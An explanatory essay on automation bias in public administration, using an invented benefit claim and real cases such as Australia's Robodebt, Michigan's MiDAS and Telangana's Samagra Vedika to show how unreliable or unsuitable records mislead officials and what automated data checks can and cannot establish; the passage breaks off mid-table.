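# Automation bias and the limits of machine assessment of data reliability in public administration

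## From a record to an administrative decision

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In public administration, it concerns officials who decide about benefits, taxes, permits or child protection using software that checks records, calculates scores or drafts text. The records may be wrong, or they may be true but fail to answer the legal question. Software detects only some of these defects, so many authorities leave the final decision to an official, who is expected to catch what the software missed. How well officials can do that with a machine's answer already on the screen is a question for psychology as much as for law and computer science.

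### One claim, step by step

Marta Keller, an invented claimant, works as a cleaner and lives with her son in a rented flat. In August her employer cut her hours, and at the end of September she applies for a housing benefit. The rule, also invented, grants the benefit to households with an income below 1,500 euros in the month of the claim. A household consists of everyone who actually lives in the flat, and households with a disabled child receive a supplement.

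Marta states on the form that she earns 1,100 euros a month and lives with her son. She attaches her September payslip and a medical certificate for her son, who is disabled. The authority's software then collects data from *registers*, which are official databases such as tax, population or vehicle records. The OECD reports that governments increasingly link such data, among other things to assess eligibility automatically. The tax register shows that Marta earned 24,000 euros last year, or 2,000 a month. The population register still lists three people at her address, because her former partner moved out in June and never reported it.

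Next, the software automatically compares the form with the registers and finds two mismatches, one in income and one in the number of residents. It then generates a *recommendation*, which here means any score, flag, summary or proposed decision that a machine gives an official. Marta's file now contains a proposed refusal, with the reason "income above limit", and a flag for a possible undeclared partner. When a caseworker opens the file, the proposal is at the top of the screen, and the form, register extracts and attachments are behind it. She signs a decision and Marta receives a letter. If Marta disagrees, she can appeal, first to the authority and then usually to a tribunal or court.

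An error can enter at each of these steps, and different people are in a position to notice it.

| Step | How an error can enter | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's statement | Marta misunderstands "household", or forgets or conceals income | The official, by asking her or reading the attachments; the software, if a register holds the same fact |
| Registers | An entry is out of date, belongs to a namesake or covers the wrong period | Marta, if she ever sees the entry; the agency that keeps the register; the official, if another document contradicts it |
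| Automated checks | A check compares the wrong fields, or no check exists for the point at issue | The developers, through testing; the official, from the whole file |
| Recommendation | The proposal rests on a wrong entry or leaves out a relevant fact | The official; later, an auditor who compares recommendations with outcomes |
| Official | The caseworker signs without opening the payslip, or misreads it | A colleague who reviews the file; Marta, once the letter arrives |
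| Decision | The letter gives the result without the data behind it | Marta or her adviser, with difficulty |
| Appeal | Marta misses the deadline, or the reviewer relies on the same register entry | A tribunal or court, if the case gets that far |

Marta knows better than anyone that her hours fell and that her partner left, but she takes part only at the beginning and the end of the process. Her chances at the end depend on whether the letter lists the data she would have to contest. Between those two points, only the caseworker can compare the form, the register extracts and the recommendation. A wrong register entry can also pass through all the later steps unchanged, because the check, the recommendation and sometimes even the review on appeal use the same entry.

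### Reliable data and suitable data

The two mismatches in Marta's file look alike on the screen but have different causes. The population register is wrong about who lives in the flat. It fails on *reliability*, which is whether a record correctly states the fact it purports to state. The tax record is correct, because Marta did earn 24,000 euros last year. It fails on *suitability*, which is whether a record, even if correct, provides the fact that the legal rule requires. The rule requires her income in September, which last year's income does not establish.

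The remedies also differ, because the population register can be corrected, while the tax record contains no mistake. Comparing it with the employer's payroll for the same year would only confirm it. To notice the problem, a person or program has to know what the rule requires and that the record covers a different period.

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, by the British public lawyers Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), describes ways a score can mislead an official, and these divide along similar lines. The software may have left out a relevant factor, or counted an irrelevant or non-existent one, and the official who relies on the score repeats the mistake. The output can also be accurate and the decision still poor, if the official treats one piece of information as the whole case or uses a recommendation built for one type of decision to make another.

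### Three kinds of system

Different kinds of software could have generated the recommendation in Marta's file. The oldest kind applies *fixed rules*. Programmers translate the legal rule into instructions, such as "if monthly income is 1,500 euros or more, propose refusal". The same data always give the same result, and anyone with access to the code can retrace how it was reached. The result is right if the programmers translated the rule correctly and the data are reliable and suitable. In Marta's case, the comparison of 2,000 with 1,500 is correct, but the refusal is still wrong.

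A *predictive score* comes from a model that developers fit to past cases. For each past claim they have a set of features *x*, such as income, household size or recent changes of address, and an outcome *y*, such as whether a reviewer found a payment error (*y* = 1) or not (*y* = 0). For a new claim the model estimates *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability of an error given those features. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 claims with a score of 0.3 contain an error. Because the score describes a group of claims, it cannot establish whether Marta's own claim contains an error. Its accuracy also depends on new claims resembling the old ones. A recession or a change in the benefit rules can make the data a model receives differ from the data it was fitted to, which is called *distribution shift*.

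The British Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model for a task of this sort. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps to select claims of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for closer review, and staff make every decision on the selected claims. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the department's earlier tools, says that 21 per cent of these reviews uncover a payment error. This figure describes the review programme and does not measure how well the new model works. If the figure is right, roughly four out of five claims that a caseworker reviews contain no payment error, so selection alone is weak evidence against a claimant.

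*Language models* generate text. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission's research service, contrasts such generative models with models that classify or predict. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and produces new content with similar features. In Marta's case, it might summarise the file for the caseworker or draft the letter of refusal. An error here can be harder to spot than a wrong figure. If a fluent summary left out the September payslip, the caseworker would have to read the file to notice, and the summary was meant to save her from doing that.

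One authority may well use all of this software on a single claim, with a fixed rule to calculate the entitlement, a score to choose claims for review and a language model to draft the letter.

### Who takes the decision

In a fully automated procedure, no official looks at the individual case before the decision takes effect. South Africa has used software to vet claims for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in 2020. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the country's High Court found the automated vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the case was on its way to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

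Kazim and Tomlinson point out that many government systems are only partly automated, with an official working alongside the software. In social protection, the OECD's *Modernising access to social protection* (2024) described automated decision-making with human involvement as more common than AI. How officials and software divide the work can vary a great deal. Some software sorts incoming cases and so determines what kind of human attention each receives. If the software had put Marta's claim in a queue for quick approval or refusal, it would have influenced the outcome before the caseworker read the claim.

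*Human oversight* means that a person can check, correct or stop a machine's output. An official's signature is evidence of oversight only if she had the time, the documents and the authority to decide differently.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The standard definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described it as people's tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. People can show this bias even when the machine is right, and relying on a mostly accurate machine will often lead to the right decision. The harm comes when it leads to the wrong one, and Mosier and Skitka distinguished two forms of this harm.

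A *commission error* is following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. Marta's caseworker commits one if she signs the proposed refusal without reading the September payslip in the file, which shows 1,100 euros. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose that the software had the right income and proposed the basic benefit, but raised no flag about the supplement for Marta's son because it does not check for medical certificates. The caseworker makes an omission error if she overlooks the certificate and approves the basic amount. Omission errors can also favour a claimant, as when an official pays someone with undeclared income because no warning appeared. Kazim and Tomlinson associate omission errors with systems that alert and commission errors with systems that advise, and the system in Marta's case does both.

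A wrong decision that follows a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove automation bias. If Marta had forgotten to attach the payslip, a careful caseworker working only from the registers might also have refused the claim. Researchers therefore need to compare people who see the machine's advice with people who decide without it.

An *override* is an official's decision that departs from the recommendation, and it can be a correction or a new mistake. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes or prior beliefs, for instance trusting a fraud flag sooner when the claimant has a foreign name. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite of over-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the term for people's reluctance to use an algorithm even after they have seen it outperform a human forecaster. It now covers any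 rejection of a machine's advice when that advice is better than one's own judgement.

### How widely authorities use such systems

The broadest count comes from the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), based on a survey of governments that lacks data for Germany and the United States. Of 36 member countries, 35 used AI in at least one area of government. Use in public services rose from 22 of 33 countries in the 2023 edition to 27 of 36 in the 2025 edition, and use in internal processes rose from 23 of 33 to 31 of 36. Generative AI was in use in 64 per cent of countries, and 15 of the 36 used it to produce reports or summaries to inform decisions. The latest figures describe practice in 2023 and 2024, so use today is probably higher. Controls were less common, with 14 countries requiring a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carrying out audits afterwards.

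A country is included in these totals if it has even one small application. Counts of applications suggest that language models are less widely used. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2025, found that 45 per cent of the government uses it examined supported decisions, sense-making or forecasting. According to a summary by the Catalan public body AOC, *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, most of the roughly 200 cases relied on fixed rules or machine learning, and generative AI was still rare. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in social security* lists client support, back-office work and fraud detection as established uses, and describes predictive analytics as not yet commonplace.

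Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 3,611 entries in the US federal inventory of AI use cases for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. About half of the 2025 entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or deployment. The doubling overstates the growth in use at least somewhat. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that it probably reflected better reporting as well as new uses, along with entries from NASA, which alone reported 425.

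Official inventories may miss what individual civil servants do on their own initiative. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) bases the figure in its title on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, only 18 per cent of whom thought their governments used AI effectively. Google sponsored the survey, and "use" can mean anything from polishing an email to assessing a claim. In interviews and case studies, Mikalef and colleagues also found that European civil servants use commercial tools outside official channels to draft, summarise and analyse. The researchers recorded concerns about over-reliance and the loss of skills. None of these sources counts the decisions about individual people that follow a machine's recommendation.

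### The human check

When critics object that a system uses poor data or treats groups unequally, authorities tend to point to the official who makes the final decision. The British department's spokesperson gave this answer about the Universal Credit trial, saying that a member of staff will always decide. If Marta's caseworker had opened the payslip, she would have made up for both the unsuitable tax record and the crude comparison.

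The assurance depends on the official looking as carefully with the machine as she would without it. An early experiment gives reason to doubt that she will. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that announced events and some without. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their instruments were always accurate. Of the six events that the aid did not announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while the students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

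Students using a flight simulator are in a very different situation from caseworkers handling a benefit file, and Kazim and Tomlinson warn against presuming that an official who works with a machine will defer to it. But if the pattern carries over, withdrawing the software could lead to more errors overall, while keeping it could make officials less attentive in the cases where it has failed and the authority is relying on them to notice.

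## How official records mislead

Even a caseworker who reads the whole file will decide wrongly if nothing in it contradicts a bad entry. Her chances of noticing depend on the kind of fault. An entry can be false from the start, out of date, or about somebody else whom the software has confused with the claimant. It can also be true, current and about the right person, but not answer the question that the law asks. Marta Keller's tax record had this last fault, which also led to about A$1.76 billion of invalid welfare debts in Australia.

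### False and outdated entries

In September 2022 Dhuli Chand, who was 102, put on wedding clothes and led a procession through Rohtak, a town in the north Indian state of Haryana. He was trying to prove to officials that he was alive and should receive his pension, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). Haryana used a family database and algorithms to identify who qualified for welfare. The database wrongly listed thousands of citizens as dead, and they lost their pensions, according to the *AI series* by The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists.

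Automated validation that checks only the form of an entry will pass a false one like this, because the date of death is a possible date and the field is complete. Only independent evidence about the same fact can expose the error, such as a recent visit to a doctor or the man appearing in person at the counter. If the pension office copied the death from the family database, the two systems will agree even if the entry is wrong.

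An outdated entry was once correct, like the population register's record of Marta's former partner. Old addresses did great harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used tax data to find and recover supposedly overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. The department running the scheme wrote to former recipients at the addresses it still held for them, which could be years old. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. When people did not respond, the department nevertheless treated this as a failure to explain a discrepancy and raised a debt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

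To spot an outdated entry, an official needs to know when someone last confirmed it. A returned letter or a phone call helps. In the Australian pilots, the clearest sign of outdated entries was the response rate for the whole group, which a caseworker looking at a single file would not have seen.

Information can also drop out of a file. Recipients with certain markers of vulnerability were supposed to receive more help or stay out of Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how staff applied these markers inconsistently and how the markers often lapsed. A missing marker is hard to notice because the file looks like that of a person who never needed one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended abolishing automatic expiry, so that staff would have to speak to the recipient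 before removing a marker.

### Entries linked to the wrong person

When two registers do not share a reliable identity number, software has to identify which entries refer to the same person, a task called *record linkage* or entity resolution. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) describes how the software systematically compares pairs of records across large datasets and classifies each pair as a match or a non-match.

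A common method of matching records weighs the agreement on each field, such as name, birth date and address. Agreement counts for more if it would rarely happen by chance. Disagreement on a field that seldom changes, like a birth date, counts heavily against a match, while disagreement on one that changes often, like an address, counts lightly. The following figures are invented and describe a benefit office looking for a claimant in a register of one million car owners.

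| Field | Records of one person agree | Records of two different people agree | Ratio if they agree | Ratio if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 0.1 |
| Birth date | 95% | 0.005% | 19,000 | 0.05 |
| Address | 70% | 0.01% | 7,000 | 0.3 |

Each ratio is how often a result occurs when the records belong to the same person, divided by how often it occurs when they belong to different people. For names that agree, this is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900. The program multiplies the ratios for all the fields. If the name and birth date agree but the address differs, the product is 900 × 19,000 × 0.3, or about 5.1 million.

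The match is weaker evidence than it sounds because the program searched a million car owners, any of whom might match by chance. If the claimant certainly owns a car, the odds that the entry is hers are about 5 to 1. If only one in ten claimants owns a car, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, so roughly two out of three matches belong to a namesake. A matching name alone is almost no evidence, since about a thousand other people in the register would share it.

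The multiplication also assumes that the fields are independent. They may not be independent if families with the same name live close together, or if clerks enter 1 January for everyone who does not know their birthday. The authority also has to choose the score above which it treats two records as a match. With a lower threshold, it finds more undeclared cars but also blames more people for cars that belong to others.

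The Indian state of Telangana has used software of this type, called Samagra Vedika, to decide who receives welfare. The system combines data on individuals from several sources, including data on assets such as cars, and Amnesty International (2024) cites reports that it attributed assets to the wrong people. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes one such case. The authorities refused subsidised food to Bismillah Bee, the widow of a rickshaw puller, because her husband supposedly owned a car. Bee and two organisations that helped her found that the car belonged to a man with a similar name. The Pulitzer Center, which presents the same investigation, describes a second woman, Maher Bee, whose family lost access to subsidised grain because of a car they did not have.

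The vehicle register may have been accurate in Bismillah Bee's case. The false statement arose when the software linked an entry in the register to her husband's profile, so correcting the register would not have helped her. An official could have found the mistake by comparing the car owner's birth date and address with the husband's, or by visiting the household. But an official who saw only the software's verdict, "owns a car", would not have known that there were two records to compare.

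Officials did have contrary information, however. According to The Reporters' Collective, they favoured the algorithm over Bee, and even after accepting that the car was not her husband's, they gave another reason to refuse her. She had waited more than seven years for her rations. Their initial trust in the profile looks like automation bias, though they may also have had instructions to follow it. The second refusal is harder to explain by trust in the machine, because by then they knew the profile was wrong.

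Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024), in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana*, conclude that thousands of people lost their subsidised food because of faulty profiles, and that the state government knew of the problem and did not fix it. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, told Al Jazeera that the earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, were opaque and led to corruption, whereas Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. It is fair to compare Samagra Vedika with the old checks, but a transparent system would have shown Bee whose car it was.

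The number of wrong matches is less clear than the individual cases. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes about two million deleted ration cards since 2016 to the system, and adds that the state was using it again for new applications. The News Minute's *Should be cautious* covers a case in which India's Supreme Court considered the cancellation of some 1.9 million cards. The court directed the state to verify all of them in the field and said the state should have been more cautious before cancelling them. Both totals count cancellations, some of which may well have been correct.

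### A true annual income and a fortnightly rule

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid Australian welfare benefits, compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. According to the Royal Commission, staff manually reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the cases most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to give more exact payment details. Robodebt replaced this slower procedure. In 2015 the government approved a plan to work through 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. It expected the budget package containing the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

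The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, sets out the calculation:

1. The software took a person's annual employment income from tax office data.
2. It spread this income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each averaged amount with the income that the person had reported for that fortnight.
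4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the report had been right.
5. If the person did not, the department demanded back the benefit that the supposed income would have ruled out.

This procedure could produce a false debt from an accurate tax record. Australian law assessed entitlement by actual income in each fortnight, so that people received help when they earned little, but an annual total does not show when income was earned.

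Take a worker who earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. The worker then loses the job, spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earns nothing and truthfully reports zero each time. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and puts A$1,000 in every fortnight. Now assume an invented rule under which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. For each fortnight on benefit, the software finds an overpayment of

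0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, although the worker owes nothing. The 10 per cent penalty that Robodebt added to its debts would bring the demand to A$6,077.50.

A payslip showing when the job ended, or a precise employment period, would expose the error. If the employer had reported that the job lasted for the first 13 fortnights, and the software had averaged earnings over only those fortnights, the income for the benefit fortnights would have stayed at zero. These dates were often missing because employers did not have to specify a period more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have protected a casual worker who had a busy week followed by a week without work.

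Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that people outside standard full-time work are unlikely to earn a stable income all year. Students are particularly exposed to errors from averaging because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Social security law had changed more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, so averaging was least accurate for the recipients who had taken that work.

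### Who had to prove the income

Under the old procedure, the department had to find evidence of a debt, and it could use its legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department instead sent recipients an income figure and required them to produce details that contradicted it. If they failed, the department kept the figure, although neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed how much of the income was earned in each fortnight.

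This was a heavy burden. The demands went back as far as five years, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. According to the Royal Commission, staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to respond online.

Replying did not always help either. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the correct annual amount, without any warning that the software would then average it and raise a debt. The department treated their confirmation of yearly income as confirmation of what they had earned each fortnight. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, or 76 per cent of those who had used the online version of the scheme.

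The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had to guess what they needed to disprove. In *The Automated Welfare State*, the legal scholar and former tribunal member Carney (2023) contrasts this with Swedish student aid. Varying income caused a similar problem there, but case officers explained the figures and gave recipients, who knew the facts, an immediate chance to correct inaccurate information.

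### What the courts found

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It had already conceded in November 2019 that such a debt was invalid, by consenting to a declaration to that effect in a test case, *Amato*. The 2021 declarations, which covered everyone in the class action, stated that a decision that someone owed a debt was not valid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly amount.

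A person can owe a debt even when the government has no valid proof of it. The government argued in court that some recipients had received too much, and the court recognised that it could establish debts properly from other evidence. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that rested largely on payslips, bank statements and similar records, and the judge thought their claims weak. A discrepancy in annual income could therefore be a reasonable prompt for an inquiry, but Robodebt wrongly treated it as if an inquiry had already established a debt.

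Individual appeals exposed the fault early but did not stop it. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department followed the tribunal's directions in the individual cases but otherwise ignored the decisions and kept using the same calculation for everyone else. Carney estimates that external tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of the errors in robodebts.

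The government later withdrew the debts and promised refunds. It also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, but the case reopened after new evidence emerged from the Royal Commission. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia set aside the approval of that settlement and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

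Excessive trust in computers explains little of this history. In-house lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy advice from the same time said that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled officers of another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Robodebt is strong evidence of what happens when an authority applies true data to the wrong question, but much weaker evidence of how caseworkers respond to a computer's recommendations.

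### From mismatch to accusation

A discrepancy between two records needs explaining, but it does not by itself establish fraud, which requires that a person knowingly deceived the authority. Robodebt's penalty was already closer to an accusation of fraud, because it required a finding that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. The department seems to have inferred that failure from the averaged debt itself.

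From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify supposed fraud and assess penalties. The system flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that MiDAS had been wrong in 93 per cent of those it reviewed. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases in which the computer made the determination. The rate should not be extended to all 53,633 cases, because staff had taken part in many of the others.

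The 93 per cent figure comes from this review of cases, not from the state Auditor General's separate audit. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), that audit found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them of fraud.

Part of the problem was missing data. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that a major fault in importing data into MiDAS often led it to accuse people without all the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which carries the newspaper's story, reports that at least 20,000 residents were falsely accused. A document that failed to import can look the same to a program as one that a claimant never sent, although only her failure to send it could be evidence about her honesty.

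Cases in which staff had some involvement are better evidence about human checks. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 of them. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454, upholding 7,582 fraud findings and reversing 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. This is far below the 93 per cent reversal rate for cases the computer decided alone, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of their involvement.

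The reasons for the reversals resemble those in Australia. In 72 per cent of them, or about a third of all the cases reviewed, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over an entire quarter to show that she had worked in weeks for which she reported no pay, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, the necessary information had arrived after the original decision, and in 5 per cent there had been no overpayment and therefore no basis for a finding of fraud.

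Some of these claimants may still have worked while claiming benefits. The agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and it said employers were often hard to persuade. But the original findings had also lacked that breakdown. Staff could not have recovered the weekly wages from the quarterly total, however carefully they reviewed it.

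## What automated data checks can establish

A quarterly wage total like the ones in Michigan passes most automated checks because it is a plausible number in the right field, under the right name. A program would reject it only if somebody had written a rule that weekly benefits require weekly wages. What a check can establish depends on what it compares an entry with, which may be a list of permitted values, the rest of the file, another register or thousands of other cases. The five kinds of check below need progressively more data.

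| Check | Input | Test | Output | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | One entry | Is the value of a permitted kind and size? | Pass or fail | Any false value within the range |
| Consistency within a file | Several entries in one file | Can they all be true together? | Pass, fail or not testable | False entries that fit together |
| Comparison between registers | Entries about the same fact from two sources | Do they agree? | Agreement or mismatch | Errors that both registers contain |
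| Anomaly detection | One file and many others | How unusual is the file? | A score | Errors that look ordinary |
| Shift detection | Past cases and new ones | Do the new cases resemble the past ones? | A warning about a case or a batch | Changes that leave the data looking the same |

### Rules for entries and files

Data validation means deciding whether a data set is fit for a given purpose by testing it against expectations that any plausible data set should meet. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) defines a validation rule as a statement that is true of some possible data sets and false of others, since a rule that no data could break would test nothing. The simplest rules concern a single value, such as the rule that an age must be a whole number and not negative, and a value that breaks that rule must be wrong. Other rules rest on experience, such as the expectation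 that an economic sector will not grow by more than 5 per cent in a quarter. Breaking one of these is only a reason to look more closely, because unusual values can be correct. For example, an authority that rejected every age above 100 would reject the correct ages of some living pensioners.

Passing automated checks does not establish that data are accurate. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) checked a public file of 303 heart patients with 14 attributes each. They found six empty cells, no duplicates and no values outside the permitted ranges, but recorded the file's accuracy as "not assessable" because they did not have the clinic's own records for comparison. They then filled the six gaps with the most common value in each column. This raised completeness from 99.9 to 100 per cent, although the clinic had never recorded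 those six values.

Consistency rules compare several entries in the same file. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (Massoli, 2026) gives the example of a questionnaire that asks whether a household received a housing allowance, how much it received and what it spent on housing. One rule is that the allowance must not exceed the spending. If a household reports an allowance of 1,200 euros and spending of 1,000, the program can establish that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Lowering the allowance to 1,000 euros would satisfy the rule, and so would changing the first answer to "no" and deleting the amount.

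Statisticians often choose between such repairs by the Fellegi–Holt principle, which is to change the set of fields with the lowest total weight, where more reliable fields have higher weights. With equal weights, they would lower the allowance, because this changes one field instead of two. A plausible replacement may do little harm in a national average, but in a decision about one household it means relying on a value that nobody reported. Massoli therefore treats the accuracy of a replacement separately from its consistency.

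If the household leaves the amount blank, the program cannot make the comparison. Massoli gives this outcome its own code, which does not count as evidence that the answers are consistent. A benefit system that displayed it as "no problems found" would falsely reassure the caseworker.

Rules can also conflict. In an example from van der Loo and de Jonge, one rule requires every man to have an income above 2,000 and another requires it to be below 1,000. No man's record can satisfy both rules, but developers who tested them on a few women's files would not notice the conflict, because every woman's record satisfies both. Software can search a set of rules for such contradictions without any case data.

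A program can also test suitability if someone has turned the legal requirement into a rule. For example, requiring the income period to be the month of the claim would have stopped Marta Keller's annual tax record, provided the record stated its period. But validation rules generally don't check whether a value belongs to the person, attribute and date under which it is filed. When linkage software attached a stranger's car to the profile of Bismillah Bee's husband, the entry "owns a car" was still well formed.

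### When true and false cases look the same

The population register lists three residents in Marta's household, but her form states that she lives alone with her son. Her partner may have moved out in June and never reported it, or he may still live there and Marta is lying. Every document in the file would be the same in either case.

A program that reads only this file must give the same verdict in both versions, because the file is identical in both. It will therefore be wrong in one of them. A larger model or more training data would not solve this, because the file would still be the same. Tossing a coin would not help either, because the chances of each verdict would be the same in both versions.

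The program can still estimate a probability from past cases. If 30 of every 100 files like Marta's turn out to be false, it can report 30 per cent, and the authority might use that figure to decide whom to telephone first. But accepting all 100 claims would mean 30 mistakes, rejecting them all would mean 70, and nothing in the files could show which 30 were false.

True and false cases usually differ at least slightly in practice, and then a check can add something. The size of the gain follows from the same kind of ratio that linkage software uses:

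odds that the case is false, given the record = odds beforehand × *P*(record | false case) ÷ *P*(record | true case).

If false cases produce a record three times as often as true ones, finding that record triples the odds that the case is false, but if both produce it equally often, the check leaves those odds unchanged.

A caseworker who reads only the file faces the same limit, but she can also call the landlord or visit the flat. A machine could supply outside evidence too, perhaps from a second register, as long as that evidence would have been different if Marta's partner had still been living with her.

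### Agreement between registers

Britain's National Fraud Initiative cross-checks data on a large scale, including payrolls, electoral registers and housing benefit claims, and sends each participating body a report of matches to investigate. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative privacy notice additional information* describes a match as a possible inconsistency that requires further investigation, and says that the automated process makes no decisions.

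If two registers agree, how much more should an official trust the entry? Suppose that 100 of 1,000 entries in a register are wrong. A second source obtained its information independently, and it supports 95 per cent of the true entries and 5 per cent of the false ones. It therefore agrees with 855 true entries and 5 false ones. Among the entries on which the sources agree, the chance of error is

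5 ÷ (5 + 855) ≈ 0.6 per cent,

compared with 10 per cent before.

Suppose instead that the second register copied the first. The two agree on all 1,000 entries, 100 of which are wrong, so the chance that an agreed entry is wrong is still 10 per cent. If the second register copied a random half of its entries and obtained the rest independently, the chance falls only to about 5.6 per cent. An official would see two registers in agreement in all three situations.

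A mismatch does not prove that an entry is false either. With the independent source, the registers disagree about 95 false entries and 45 true ones, so the first register was right in nearly a third of the mismatches.

Copying can be indirect. *Data Fusion* (2015) counts two sources as dependent if they take the same part of their data from a common source, even through intermediaries. If the tax office and the vehicle authority both obtain addresses from the population register, both will list Marta's former partner at her flat. Programs that settle conflicts by giving more weight to sources with a good record also become ineffective when some sources copy from a good one, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015).

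Shared errors can reveal copying between data sources. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) compares this to a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who both know the material will give the same right answers, but the same unusual wrong answers suggest that one copied from the other. Likewise, two registers that share many false values are probably connected. To use this test, however, an authority must first find out which values are false. It is easier to record where each entry came from and how it changed on the way, which Darapaneni and colleagues call its lineage. An official who can see that the vehicle authority took an address from the population register will not count the two records as separate confirmations of it.

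### Unusual records and false alarms

An anomaly detector compares a file with many others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) includes some methods that count how many past examples are similar to a new one and flag the new one if there are few. These methods don't need a legal rule or a second register, so they can find errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a salary with two extra zeros.

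An unusual record can be correct, as when a cleaner has four employers. Wrong records can also look ordinary. Robodebt's averaged incomes, for instance, were steadier than many recipients' real earnings.

An authority that has kept its past corrections can train a model to predict errors directly. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on earlier survey answers in both their raw and their validated form. For each new questionnaire, the model estimates the probability that a raw value is wrong, and staff review the questionnaires with the highest priority first. A model trained this way can learn only from errors that someone corrected. If earlier reviewers regularly overlooked a certain kind of error, those errors count as correct values in the training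 data.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 records are wrong, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Wrong records | Correct records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
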